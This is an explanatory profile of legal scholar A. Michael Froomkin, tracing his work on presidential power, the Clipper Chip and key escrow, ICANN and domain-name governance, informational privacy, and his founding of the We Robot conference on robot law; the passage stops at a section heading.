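# A. Michael Froomkin: from internet law to robot law

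## Who is Michael Froomkin, and what brought him to internet law?

A. Michael Froomkin is an American legal scholar at the University of Miami who has written about encryption, internet governance and privacy since the mid-1990s, and about robots and artificial intelligence since the 2010s. He matters to the law of robots and AI because he co-founded the We Robot conference in 2012 and wrote and edited some of the field's early work. When he won a university-wide prize, the University of Miami's *Faculty Senate Honors A. Michael Froomkin* (2020) called him a "foundational thinker" in both internet law and robot law. The praise comes from his employer, but it is fair to link him with both fields.

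According to his University of Miami profile, Froomkin earned a BA in economics and history at Yale in 1982, an MPhil at Cambridge in 1984 and a law degree at Yale in 1987. He then clerked for John F. Grady, chief judge of the federal trial court in Chicago (1987–88), and Stephen F. Williams of the federal appeals court in Washington (1988–89). From 1989 to 1992 he practiced international arbitration in the London office of the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering. Miami hired him as an associate professor in 1992, made him a full professor in 1998 and gave him its Distinguished Faculty Scholar Award in 2020. He sits on the advisory boards of two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

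When Michael Froomkin was appointed to a named chair, the University of Miami's *Miami Law Celebrates the Appointment of Professor A. Michael Froomkin* (2011) described him as an expert in internet law and administrative law. He worked in administrative law before internet law.

### A scholar of government power

Administrative law governs how government agencies make rules and decisions, and how courts review them. Congress might pass a statute that calls for clean air and leave an agency to decide how much of each pollutant a factory may emit. The agency may also issue permits, fine offenders and judge disputes, although nobody elected its staff. The main American law addressing that problem is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under the APA, an agency that wants to bind the public with a rule must generally publish a proposal, take comments, give reasons for rejecting the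 serious ones, and defend the rule in court if someone it harms sues.

Froomkin entered this field as a student. Froomkin (1987), in *In Defense of Administrative Agency Autonomy*, asked whether Congress may create agencies whose heads the president cannot fire at will. The Supreme Court had said yes in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but on the vague ground that the official's work was not "purely executive". By the mid-1980s the Justice Department and many scholars thought such agencies were unconstitutional.

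His solution was to separate presidential powers from executive ones. The Constitution gives some powers to the president personally, such as command of the armed forces, and Congress cannot interfere with those. Other executive tasks can belong to any executive branch official, and Congress may shield that official from political dismissal. Part of his evidence was a clause that lets the president demand written opinions from the heads of departments, since there would be little reason to grant so small a power if the president could simply fire them all.

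He also had a practical worry about what Congress could do when a president refused to carry out a law. In 1984 Congress passed a law to make agencies use competitive bidding. President Reagan signed it while declaring it unconstitutional, and his budget office told agencies to ignore it. Congress could give in, cut off money for programs it wanted, or impeach. Froomkin thought Congress needed a milder option and that independent agencies provided one.

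He continued the argument about presidential power in two 1994 articles, *The Imperial Presidency's New Vestments* and *Still Naked After All These Words*, and turned to government-owned companies in *Reinventing the Government Corporation* (1995). None of this suggests an interest in computers. In his thanks for the 2020 award, he explained the change by saying that his colleague Caroline Bradley had told him almost thirty years earlier to stop playing with the internet or "make my technology hobby my job". This doesn't explain why he chose his particular subject, but a likely reason is that the government had just launched an encryption policy in a way that avoided most of the controls administrative lawyers care about.

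### The Clipper Chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip in April 1993 and approved it as a federal standard in February 1994. The chip went into telephones and scrambled calls with SKIPJACK, a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government. Buyers would get stronger encryption than the existing national standard. In exchange, the government would keep a copy of the key to every chip.

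This arrangement is called key escrow: a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key so that the government can decrypt messages when authorized. The word is a little misleading, as Froomkin (1995), in *The Metaphor Is the Key*, pointed out, because the escrow mainly benefits the government and not the owner of the key. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, explained the mechanism through two callers, Alice and Bob, and an FBI agent with a court order to tap Alice's line:

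1. Each chip receives a serial number and a permanent key of its own, the unit key, at manufacture. The government splits the unit key in two. One half goes to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to an office of the Treasury. Either half is useless alone.
2. Alice calls Bob and presses a button. Their telephones agree on a session key, which serves for that one call, and the chips use it to scramble the conversation.
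3. Each chip also sends a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. This is a short string of data that holds the session key, locked with the unit key, together with the chip's serial number and a checksum. A "family key", the same for all Clipper chips, locks the whole package again. A chip will not talk to another chip that fails to send a valid LEAF.
4. The agent records the call, opens the outer layer with the family key and reads the serial number of Alice's chip.
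5. The agent sends that number to both escrow offices and certifies that a legal authorization exists. They release the two halves of the unit key without investigating the certification themselves.
6. The reunited unit key unlocks the session key, and the session key unlocks the call.

From then on the agent can decrypt every Clipper call on Alice's telephone. Since the unit key is burned into the chip, she can restore her security only by buying a new one. Bob loses his privacy only when he talks to Alice.

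The government had a serious case for this. The FBI estimated that wiretaps played a part in 2,200 convictions a year, and unbreakable telephone encryption would end much of that. Officials also argued that Clipper took nothing away from anyone, because the police would need the same court order as before and callers would gain protection against criminals, business rivals and foreign spies. Froomkin accepted that everyone might be worse off if lawful wiretaps stopped working. The figures impressed him less, since nobody knew how many of those convictions depended on the wiretaps, and courts had authorized only 919 taps nationwide in 1992. As late as September 1994, the FBI had not identified a single investigation that encryption had hampered.

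He also doubted that Clipper would merely preserve the status quo. The cost of listening had partly protected Americans from mass eavesdropping. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had needed 6,000 people to monitor telephones in a country of 17 million. Froomkin expected voice recognition to remove that limit, because computers could pick out speakers and search for words all day and "do not collect overtime".

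### A voluntary scheme and a compulsory one

The obvious objection to Clipper was that criminals would use other encryption. Officials reasonably replied that a secure call needs compatible equipment at both ends, so a few holdouts would hardly matter if Clipper became the market standard. But Congress had never given the executive branch power to control private encryption, or even to set up an escrow system.

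So the administration used government purchasing to promote Clipper. NIST issued it as a Federal Information Processing Standard, a type of notice that normally helps federal offices choose computer equipment. The Justice Department announced that it was buying 9,000 Clipper telephones with money from confiscated criminal assets, which it could spend without asking Congress. The administration also planned to exempt Clipper from the export ban on strong encryption. Bulk orders would lower the price, and anyone who wanted a secure line to the government would have to buy the same device.

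Froomkin called this an "un-rule rule". NIST published a draft and received hundreds of comments, but dismissed many of them by arguing that a voluntary standard could harm no one, even though the plan was to drive the alternatives out of the market. Hardly anyone could sue, because a plaintiff needs a concrete legal injury and an optional standard does not formally inflict one. The safeguards on the keys were also loose, because the Attorney General could change the escrow procedures without public notice.

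He concluded that the scheme violated the spirit of the APA but not its letter. He proposed a narrow remedy, in which Congress would take back control of the confiscated money so that the executive would have to ask Congress for the telephones and defend them in public. He did not want lawsuits over every technical standard, since the system usually worked well.

He also did not think a voluntary Clipper was unconstitutional. The government may publish a standard, buy equipment, recommend it to the public and hold keys that people surrender by choice. Anyone who objects can buy another product, or encrypt a message with a different cipher before using a Clipper device. Froomkin was willing to correct his own side on the law. In September 1995 a member of the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for programmers who championed private encryption, posted a tirade against regulating encryption.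 Froomkin (1995) replied that the "well-intentioned rant" had some of the law wrong, and referred readers to his Clipper article.

But if Clipper was so easy to avoid, the government might one day require everyone who used strong encryption to escrow their keys. That would remove the choice on which his defense of the voluntary scheme rested, and it would raise questions under several parts of the Bill of Rights.

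The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, gave opponents of compulsory escrow their best argument. Froomkin reasoned that making people hand over a carefully guarded key is a search, and escrow would require it before anyone suspected them of anything. Yet the Supreme Court had approved some searches without a warrant or suspicion when the government had "special needs" beyond ordinary policing, as with drug tests for customs employees in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989). Compulsory escrow closely resembled those tests. Its purpose was to deter crime more than to collect evidence, and a separate warrant for each of millions of keys would be impractical. But the Court had not extended the exception to ordinary people's homes. Froomkin thought private, noncommercial users could probably refuse to surrender their keys, while businesses might have to comply.

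It was harder to tell whether escrow violated the First Amendment. Escrow would force people to disclose their keys, discourage some from speaking freely, and expose dissidents who relied on anonymity. But the cases that protected dissident groups' membership lists concerned public disclosure, whereas the government promised to keep the keys secret. The Fifth Amendment, which bars compelled self-incrimination, offered a weaker argument against escrow. People who deposit a key before making any calls do not incriminate themselves, because they have not used it yet.

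The answer repeatedly depended on weighing privacy against law enforcement and national security, and judges had no precedent for how much weight to give either side. Froomkin found it "a distressingly close question".

### Metaphors and archetypes

Judges tend to compare a new technology with an old one. They could treat railroads much like highways, but airplanes forced a change in the law because every flight over private land was a trespass under the old rules. Froomkin expected courts to understand encryption through one of four comparisons, and he thought the choice of comparison might decide the case.

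Encryption would get the least legal protection if courts treated it like a car. Police may stop drivers at a checkpoint without suspecting any of them, and the Supreme Court upheld a sobriety checkpoint in 1990 even though only about 1.5 percent of the drivers were drunk. If a message is a vehicle on the "information superhighway", its LEAF is like a license plate, and officials may spot-check messages for valid plates. Froomkin suggested that it might be time to drop the highway metaphor.

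Encryption would fare best if it were treated as a language. The government cannot require people to speak English on the telephone or to supply it with translations. The cryptologist Dorothy Denning objected that encrypted text is not really speech, because it contains no words or phrases and the reader must still know the language of the original. Froomkin answered that the First Amendment also protects pictures and silent protest, and that nobody would deny its protection to a person who talks through a voice synthesizer. This is a good answer to Denning, but it does not fully make the case against escrow, because telephone calls are also protected speech and police can tap them with a warrant.

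If a cipher is treated as a safe, much depends on whether the lock uses a key or a combination. Courts can make a defendant hand over a physical key, but Froomkin found no authority on a combination that exists only in the owner's head, which is the closest match to a memorized passphrase. He liked this comparison because it left judges room to make new law. Its weakness is that e-mail travels, unlike a safe, and the Supreme Court had been giving travelers' luggage less and less protection. The last comparison is to a house, which has the strongest protection of all, and people often encrypt their messages at home. But a court could decide that this protection no longer applies once a message is sent.

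Judges also bring their fears to such a choice. Froomkin described the debate as caught between two archetypes, Big Brother and the conspirator. Suppose a law required every television set to contain a microphone that the police could switch on only with a judge's approval. People would laugh at it, however careful the safeguards, because they would think of George Orwell's *1984*. But Americans have an equally old fear of secret plotters. Froomkin traced it from the Puritans, through a New England panic about the Bavarian Illuminati, a society that no longer existed, to the drug kingpins and terrorists of his own day. Since President Reagan declared his War on Drugs in 1982, the government had won nearly every search and seizure case in the Supreme Court.

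Froomkin warned that judges who would otherwise reject compulsory key escrow could come to accept it after a major crime that encryption had plausibly helped to hide. The courts never tested this on the Clipper chip, because Congress did not make escrow compulsory.

### What became of Clipper

The public would not buy Clipper, and by the time of his sequel Froomkin could describe it as a curiosity. Its sister chip, Capstone, did better. It ran the Fortezza card, which encrypted e-mail and computer files, and the Defense Department adopted the card for its messaging system, with a projected two million users. But escrow worked less well for e-mail. Bob's chip sets the session key for his message without any input from Alice's, so an agent who wants to read Alice's incoming mail may need the unit keys of Bob and everyone else who writes to her, as well as her own. Froomkin called this the "pile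 of keys" problem.

The administration tried again with a plan that opponents named "Son of Clipper". Private companies would hold the keys, and in return software makers could export products with keys of up to 64 bits instead of the usual 40. But these products could not communicate with unescrowed systems, their makers could not publish the source code for outside experts to check, and each escrow company had to employ someone with a SECRET security clearance. By mid-1996 the plan was in serious doubt.

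Froomkin did not regard the wider policy as a complete failure, though. He wrote that if the government's aim was delay, it seemed to have succeeded. Many American software companies were reluctant to make one version for home and a weaker one for abroad, so the export limits also held back encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Windows 95, for example, shipped with no encryption.

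## What did he argue about ICANN and about privacy?

In 2000 Froomkin published a 170-page article attacking the government for making policy through research contracts with ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a private nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. The government had tried to make policy a few years earlier by buying telephones containing the Clipper Chip, but this time the policy took hold. Froomkin also published a long article on privacy that year, in which he worried about companies as much as about the government.

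### The root file

Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the domain name system (DNS) lets people use names instead. When someone types an address ending in miami.edu, their computer requests the matching number from a nearby name server. If that server does not have it, the query goes up a chain of other servers. The chain leads up to the root, a small file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .edu, and where to find the full register of names in each. In 2000 the file had 252 entries and was stored on a computer in Herndon, Virginia.

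No law made anyone use that file, but thirteen root servers held copies of it, and almost every other computer relied on those servers because the most common DNS software used them by default. Froomkin explained in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that the data was authoritative "because the right people use it". A domain missing from the root was invisible to nearly everyone, so whoever controlled the file could decide whether .shop or .union would exist. The United States could even have cut off an enemy's country domain, though probably only once, since the root servers abroad would then have stopped copying the file. The more practical power was to refuse to list a name unless its owner accepted certain conditions.

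The United States acquired this power without planning to. Jon Postel, a graduate student at UCLA, began coordinating internet names and numbers in the 1970s on a Defense Department grant. In 1993 the National Science Foundation hired Network Solutions to register names, and from 1995 it let the company charge $50 a year for each. Names soon became valuable, and "cybersquatters" registered other people's trademarks and offered to sell them back. Trademark owners fought the creation of new top-level domains, where the same thing could happen again. Foreign governments asked why one country should control the system.

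In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of the root servers outside the government's control to take their data from his own machine. Most did. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on the internet, told him to reverse the change, and Postel called it a test.

### Policy by contract

That same month the Commerce Department proposed an ordinary regulation for the DNS. The proposal met strong opposition, and Congress had never clearly given the department power to make such a rule. So in June 1998 the department instead issued the White Paper, a policy statement with no legal force. The White Paper called for a private nonprofit corporation to come forward and take over. Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, organized ICANN in response. Postel died that October, just before it opened.

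The department then signed a series of agreements. Under the first, ICANN would study how to privatize the DNS by running it as if it were already private. The department could end the arrangement on 120 days' notice. In November 1999, under pressure from the department, Network Solutions promised to accept registrations only from sellers that ICANN had approved. ICANN could now dictate what those sellers put in their customers' contracts, so it could set terms for every owner of a .com, .org or .net name. Congress had not passed a statute on any of this.

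ICANN used its new power to make every domain name owner accept arbitration with any trademark holder in the world who objected to the name. Suppose an airline wants a small plumbing business's domain name. The airline chooses an arbitration company from ICANN's list and can bring the case for under $1,000. The plumber has 20 days to answer from the day the notice goes out, even if he never sees it. If the airline loses, it can still sue whenever it likes, but if the plumber loses, he must file a lawsuit within ten days or lose the name.

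Froomkin expected the arbitration companies to compete for business by favoring the trademark holders who chose them. He had served on an expert panel that advised the United Nations' intellectual property agency on domain names, and he disclosed that he was a director of a group that worked with one of ICANN's approved arbitration companies. He called cheap arbitration against real cybersquatters "a very laudable objective". But the system favored some trademark owners at the expense of some name owners, and he thought a legislature should make that choice.

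### The dilemma

ICANN defended itself by saying that it only set technical standards. Its chair, Esther Dyson, said that it "governs the plumbing, not the people". This would have been a good defense if true, because the government may rely on private groups to set technical standards, such as how much insulation makes a wire safe. Froomkin agreed that some of ICANN's work was technical, such as assigning the numbers behind domain names, but he did not think that changing the terms of more than twenty million registrations could count as setting a technical standard.

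Froomkin argued that if ICANN was making policy, it was doing so illegally, whether for the government or on its own.

If ICANN acted for the government, then the APA applied, and the Commerce Department should have published the arbitration rules for comment and defended them in court. ICANN's corporate charter would not necessarily exempt it. The Supreme Court had held in 1995 that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government for constitutional purposes, although a statute said otherwise. The case against ICANN was weaker, since the government appointed most of Amtrak's board and none of ICANN's. But ICANN owed all its influence and income to the root, which the department could take back. Froomkin considered the argument strong but "not unassailable".

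If ICANN was independent, the department had given public power to a private group, contrary to the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that limits how far the government may hand its powers to someone else. The doctrine mostly concerns what Congress gives to agencies, but in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court applied it to a private industry. A statute had let the producers of more than two-thirds of a district's coal, together with a majority of its miners, fix minimum wages for the whole district. A mine owner could stay out only by paying a ruinous tax, which the Court did not consider a real choice. The Court also objected that the law let businesses regulate their own competitors.

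Likewise, a domain owner who refused ICANN's terms had to go without a working name. Froomkin thought ICANN's position was even worse than the coal boards', because Congress had at least voted for the boards.

The argument is attractive because it does not depend on how closely the department supervised ICANN, which was hard to tell from outside. Its weakness was its reliance on *Carter Coal*. The Supreme Court had not decided a case on private delegation for sixty years, and many scholars thought the doctrine was dead, along with the other rulings that had blocked Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Froomkin answered that the doctrine rested on a principle nobody had abandoned, that people should not regulate others when their own interests are at stake. He also pointed to Texas, where the state supreme court had recently struck down a cotton growers' foundation that could charge farmers to pay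 for killing boll weevils.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy. The Court upheld the arrangement because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. This fits Froomkin's view that much depends on whether an agency reviews the private body's decisions. The ruling also means that a department in Commerce's position would do better to admit that it was in charge and follow the APA.

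### The remedy and the reply

Froomkin wanted to confine ICANN to technical work and divide policy decisions among five to thirty "policy partners", including governments, regional bodies such as the European Union, and private organizations. Each would create a limited number of top-level domains and set its own rules for them. A lottery would decide who picked first, so that no two partners could create the same domain. He rejected a treaty organization, which he thought would be no more accountable than ICANN.

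By the time Froomkin testified to the Senate in February 2001, ICANN had chosen its first new domains. According to *ICANN Governance* (Froomkin, 2001), more than forty applicants each paid $50,000 and had three minutes to address the board. ICANN turned down .union after a board member speculated that the labor organizations behind it were undemocratic, and .iii because somebody thought it was hard to pronounce. ICANN defended approving so few domains as a "proof of concept". Froomkin replied that engineers thought the root could hold at least tens of thousands of domains, and that an artificial shortage would cause the land rush ICANN feared.

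Froomkin had been arguing with Sims, by then ICANN's chief counsel, since 1999. Sims wanted to keep ordinary users from electing directors themselves, in case a "determined minority" captured the board and destabilized the internet. In *Response to Sims*, Froomkin (1999) accepted that a purely technical body would not need to represent the public, but said such a body would not have a trademark policy either. He offered to "let bygones be bygones" if ICANN promised to stop there.

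Sims and Cynthia Bauerly, another of ICANN's lawyers, replied to the longer article in 2002, arguing that ICANN violated neither the APA nor the Constitution. In his rejoinder, *Form and Substance in Cyberspace*, Froomkin (2002) stressed that the government was still asserting control over the domain name system and repeated that ICANN should keep to technical coordination.

No court appears to have decided which side was right, and the question has mattered much less since the Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire on October 1, 2016. If the department no longer directs ICANN or lends it the root, there is little agency action left for the APA to govern. Froomkin wrote in 2000 that full privatization would solve the legal problem but would be unacceptable, because ICANN answered to nobody except the department. Crocker's *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI's ICANN Accountability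 Concerns* answered two critics who had the same worry as the handover approached. Thomas Lenard and Larry White granted that ICANN had made "no major missteps" but feared what would happen once it lost outside supervision.

### Informational privacy

ICANN also required the owners of .com, .org and .net names to list their names, addresses and telephone numbers in a public database. Froomkin saw this as one small part of a much larger loss of privacy. In *The Death of Privacy?*, Froomkin (2000) defined informational privacy as "the ability to control the acquisition or release of information about oneself". The definition is narrower than the constitutional right to privacy, which also covers a person's freedom to make intimate decisions.

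Most privacy laws at the time reasonably focused on how organizations stored and reused data, since most of the harm comes at that stage. Froomkin wanted the law to begin earlier, with collection, because people lose most of their control once their information is in a database. A security camera intrudes little if a guard just watches the screen for crimes, more if the owner keeps the tapes, and far more if a computer can search them for a particular face.

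Many of the tools already existed. London police were using a system called Mandrake to compare pictures from 144 cameras with photographs of known criminals. Froomkin expected someone to eventually link such cameras to driver's license photographs, so that a shop could recognize customers as they entered and decide how much to charge them. A Swiss telephone company had stored the movements of a million mobile phone users for more than six months. The advertising company DoubleClick tracked people from one website to another. For less than $100, an employer could buy a program that secretly recorded everything a worker did on a computer and e-mailed reports to the boss. Intelligence agencies ran e-mails and faxes through programs that looked for suspicious words, and Froomkin expected the programs to become more sophisticated as artificial intelligence improved.

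He also worried about predictive profiling, which uses personal data to pick out people who might do something dangerous. Airlines already screened passengers this way, and after the Columbine massacre of 1999, American schools had begun to assess children for potential violence. Such a system can affect even people it never flags, because they may avoid doing anything unusual that could get them flagged.

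### Three obstacles

Froomkin called the first obstacle to better protection "privacy myopia." People sell their data too cheaply because they consider each disclosure by itself, while the buyer considers the whole profile.

Suppose a shopper visits the same supermarket 200 times a year, and each time the store offers her five cents off for showing her loyalty card (all the numbers here are invented). One shopping list reveals almost nothing, so she accepts, and by the end of the year she has made $10. But the 200 lists together show that she is pregnant, drinks less than she used to and is short of money. She would not have sold that profile for less than $50. The store values it at $30, or 15 cents a visit, so it is glad to pay five. If they had bargained over the whole profile at the start, the store would not have met her price.

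This is hard to prove in a real case, because a shopper who takes the discount may not care much about her privacy. But she can hardly judge whether the discount is a fair price for her data if she does not know what the store will combine it with.

The First Amendment was the second obstacle. A bookseller knows what her customers buy, and a law that stops her from telling anyone restricts true speech. The Supreme Court later showed how serious this problem was when it struck down a Vermont law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The law restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. Rules about collecting data may be easier to defend. Froomkin thought that if they were constitutional, courts would be more likely to uphold bans on republishing illegally collected data.

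The last obstacle was fear of what other people may do when nobody is watching, the same fear of the conspirator that Froomkin had described in the Clipper debate. This fear has some basis. British police had put cameras all over the country, most of the public approved, and Froomkin accepted that the cameras reduced street crime or at least moved it elsewhere.

### Four remedies

These obstacles help explain why none of the leading remedies was enough. Under self-regulation, companies write their own privacy rules. They have little reason to make strict ones if customers do not notice what they are giving away, and many of the people DoubleClick tracked had probably never heard of it.

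People can protect themselves with privacy-enhancing technology such as encryption, which can hide the contents of a message. But a mobile phone still has to send its location to the network to receive calls. Froomkin thought total secrecy was rarely possible unless one "lives alone in a cabin in the woods".

Data-protection law gives people rights over their information without making them bargain for each one, so it handles privacy myopia better. The European Union's 1995 directive was probably the most comprehensive example. An American version would have to comply with the First Amendment, though, and fear leads people everywhere to press for exceptions. When Swiss customers began buying prepaid phones they could use anonymously, their government proposed making them register, citing national security.

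The fourth idea was to make personal data the property of the person it describes, so that companies would have to pay for it. This would not help the shopper in the example, because she could already sell her data and did so for $10.

In 1999 Scott McNealy, the head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, said, "You have zero privacy. Get over it." The writer David Brin was more hopeful. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that if the cameras were coming anyway, citizens should insist on being able to watch the powerful in return. Froomkin found the case for giving up on privacy "disturbingly strong", but concluded that a mixture of legal and technical measures could still save some of it.

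His own examples give this modest claim some support. The FBI proposed that telephone networks in big cities be able to monitor one in every hundred lines at once, then withdrew the plan after an outcry. The Clinton administration quickly dropped a proposal to let investigators plant secret access programs in suspects' computers. These were partial victories, since by one civil liberties group's estimate, the FBI's revised plan would still have required enough capacity for 136,000 simultaneous wiretaps in the Los Angeles area.

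His warning about stored phone records has held up well. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained almost 13,000 location points covering 127 days of one man's phone records. The Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for such records. But the ruling did not stop phone companies from collecting them, and Froomkin had wanted the law to start with collection.

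## How did he come to found a conference on robots?

Froomkin criticized ICANN in law reviews and Senate testimony. In 1999 he and a few others, including David Post, another professor of internet law, also founded ICANNWatch, a website that followed and criticized ICANN's decisions. ICANN met four times a year in cities around the world, and few domain name owners could afford to attend.

### What makes a rule legitimate?

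Froomkin had argued that ICANN's rules were unlawful, but that left open how to make rules for the internet fairly. Froomkin (2003), in *Habermas@discourse.net*, took his answer from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a rule is legitimate if everyone it affects could agree to it in an open discussion. Anyone affected must be free to join, raise any point and question anyone else's, and nobody may win by making threats.

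Decisions cannot wait until everyone agrees. Froomkin said in CircleID's *Interview With Michael Froomkin* that people need to agree on a procedure, and can then settle many questions by vote, though not questions about fundamental rights. If they cannot agree on the procedure, those who impose it must sincerely believe that it is fair to everyone and that the objectors are misinformed or mistaken about their own interests. This condition seems too easy to meet, since most boards can believe that about their critics.

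Froomkin thought the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) came close to putting Habermas's theory into practice, though the theory can sound too idealistic to use. The IETF is a largely volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue about a draft. A proposal goes forward once the group reaches "rough consensus", and people can often ignore a standard that turns out badly. In 1992 participants complained that the small board at the top was out of touch with them, and the IETF changed its procedures.

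ICANN also said that it worked by consensus. Froomkin told CircleID that its resemblance to the IETF proved to be "sizzle rather than steak". In 2000 ICANN let ordinary internet users elect some of its directors. The users chose a candidate whom most of the board distrusted, and ICANN then abolished the elections. Some members of the original "interim" board had extended their own terms three times. Froomkin wanted the directors to discuss every decision on public mailing lists and hold their meetings online where everyone could watch, though he seemed to doubt that this would happen.

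ICANN had a harder job than the IETF, as Froomkin acknowledged. Engineers all gain from a common e-mail format, even if it is not their favorite, but when two companies want the same domain name, one has to lose. So the IETF's success is only weak evidence that open discussion can settle disputes over money. But ICANN could have kept its elections despite the difficulty of its job.

### A blog and a journal of praise

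ICANNWatch was too specialized for much of what Froomkin wanted to write, so in September 2003 he started a personal blog, Discourse.net. In *Why It's Called Pandagon*, Froomkin (2004) confirmed that he had named the blog after the Habermas article. In one of his first posts, he said that he mainly wanted to join an existing conversation.

He had planned to use the blog to think aloud about his academic work. After a year, he wrote in *A Year Already?* (2004) that it had become far more political than he expected. Government lawyers were defending torture and the indefinite detention of American citizens without charge, and he did not want to find in twenty years that he had been too busy to object. He kept most of his academic writing elsewhere, where he had room to be precise.

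He did share some drafts on the blog. In *New Paper 'When AIs Outperform Doctors'* (2018), he posted the abstract of an article on medical AI and asked for comments. The one reader who replied liked it but found it a bit wordy. In *Interviewed on AI & Medicine*, later that year, he wrote that he was revising the article and would post a new version.

In 2009 he founded Jotwell, short for the Journal of Things We Like (Lots). American law schools publish hundreds of journals, and a professor can't easily tell which new articles outside her own specialty are worth reading. Each subject on Jotwell has its own editors, who recruit other scholars to each write at least one short review a year of a recent work they admire. Beiley (2026), in *Jotwell*, described it as a place where legal scholars identify and celebrate their colleagues' latest work. Because the reviewers choose work they admire,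 Jotwell is useful as a reading list but less useful as a check on bad scholarship. When an article has no review, the reviewers may have disliked it or never read it.

### "The next Internet"

In 2011 the University of Miami invited papers for a new conference, We Robot, to take place the following April. Froomkin has explained several times that he turned to robots because of the internet.

Froomkin explains this most clearly in GE's *Robot Law* (2016), an interview about a book of papers from the conference. Asked why he was publishing the book then, he said, "It goes back to my experience with the Internet." When he began writing about the internet in the mid-1990s, engineers had already set its basic standards, and their choices about privacy, security and domain names had legal consequences they could never have imagined. Robots looked likely to spread as widely as the internet had,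 but their standards were "not quite baked", so lawyers could still help engineers design around some of the problems.

He had said much the same before the first conference. In Miami New Times' *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012), he compared robotics to the internet 25 years earlier and complained that engineers did not see what could go wrong when people used their inventions. Froomkin said that if a veteran's thought-controlled artificial leg kicked someone who annoyed him, the law had no framework for deciding who was to blame.

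The *Official 'We Robot 2012' Press Release* (2012) opened with the words "Robots are the next Internet", but added that robots, unlike the Internet, act directly on the physical world and can hurt people. Froomkin told readers to imagine "an iPhone with a corkscrew and a chainsaw attached". He expected early design changes to prevent some problems and small changes in the law to solve others. In some cases, though, he expected what robots could do to conflict with policies that people valued.

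His favorite example of a missed chance was the domain name system. At the 2015 conference, Post asked what, in hindsight, people should have told the internet's designers in 1983. According to *Multiplicity* (2015), a net.wars column by the journalist Wendy Grossman, Froomkin replied that "just one lawyer" in the room could have changed the system's design. A lawyer would have known, for instance, that trademark law lets an airline and a faucet maker both call themselves Delta, but only one of them can own delta.com. Froomkin added that changes are easier early on, when fewer people use a technology and less money depends on it.

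This is plausible, but it does not explain everything he disliked about ICANN. By 1998 many lawyers were involved, including Jon Postel's. A lawyer involved earlier might have prevented some fights over domain names, but probably not the Commerce Department's decision to make policy by contract.

We Robot may also have been an attempt to create the kind of open discussion that Froomkin had admired at the IETF. This is an inference, since he did not mention Habermas or the IETF in any of these explanations.

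### Lawyers and engineers in one room

The first We Robot took place at the University of Miami on April 21 and 22, 2012. The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* names only Froomkin as founder. Net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026) lists two co-founders with him, Ryan Calo, a law professor now at the University of Washington, and Ian Kerr, who taught law and philosophy at the University of Ottawa. The accounts are easy to reconcile because Froomkin organized and chaired the first meeting, while Calo served on its program committee.

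The call for papers, which Calo (2011) published in *We Robot*, set out an unusual format. Authors send in the full text weeks ahead, the organizers post it online, and everyone is supposed to read it before arriving. A discussant, often from another field, presents the paper in place of the author, with up to ten minutes to explain and criticize it. The author then has five minutes to answer, and the audience gets the rest of the session. Engineers could also show what they were building without writing a paper, and describe any legal trouble they had run into.

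The first paper in 2012 was by the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart, who warned against what they called the android fallacy, the habit of treating a robot as a person because it looks like one. Smart preferred to think of a robot as a really fancy hammer. If one driverless car had its computer hidden in the dashboard and another had a humanoid robot in the driver's seat, both machines would do the same job. But a court might be tempted to go easier on the manufacturer of the second, as if the robot were a chauffeur who had made his own mistake.

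Another group, including the engineer Lisa Shay and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, gave 52 programmers the same record of one car's speed on a commute and asked them to write software that would issue speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. A speed limit is about as exact as a law can be, so the results were a good warning that turning a law into code involves decisions the legislature never made.

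The best-known idea presented at We Robot is probably Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", from 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. Froomkin had described the same danger in the GE interview a week earlier. In his example, eight robots patrol a shopping mall while one badly paid guard watches eight screens. The guard gets bored and misses something, and his employer blames him, although hardly anyone could have stayed alert in that job.

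A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the conference returned to Elish's idea that year. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case only partly fits the idea, because the driver deserved some of the blame. Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking, but police said the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone.

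Froomkin chaired the Miami conferences of 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2019, and the tenth edition, held online in 2021. Other universities, including Stanford, Yale and Ottawa, hosted the rest. *The 10th Annual "We Robot" Law/Robotics/AI Conference Coming to U. Miami*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the event "a very big one, and very highly regarded". The organizers skipped 2024 to return to the original April schedule and met in Windsor, Ontario, in 2025.

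We Robot met in Europe for the first time in April 2026, in Berlin. Tech Policy Lab's *WeRobot 2026* listed comparing different countries' regulations as a main theme. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027* announces the fifteenth conference for April 22 to 24, 2027, at Oxford. Keri Grieman, a researcher at the institute, will chair it, and the University of Miami is still a sponsor.

### The two books

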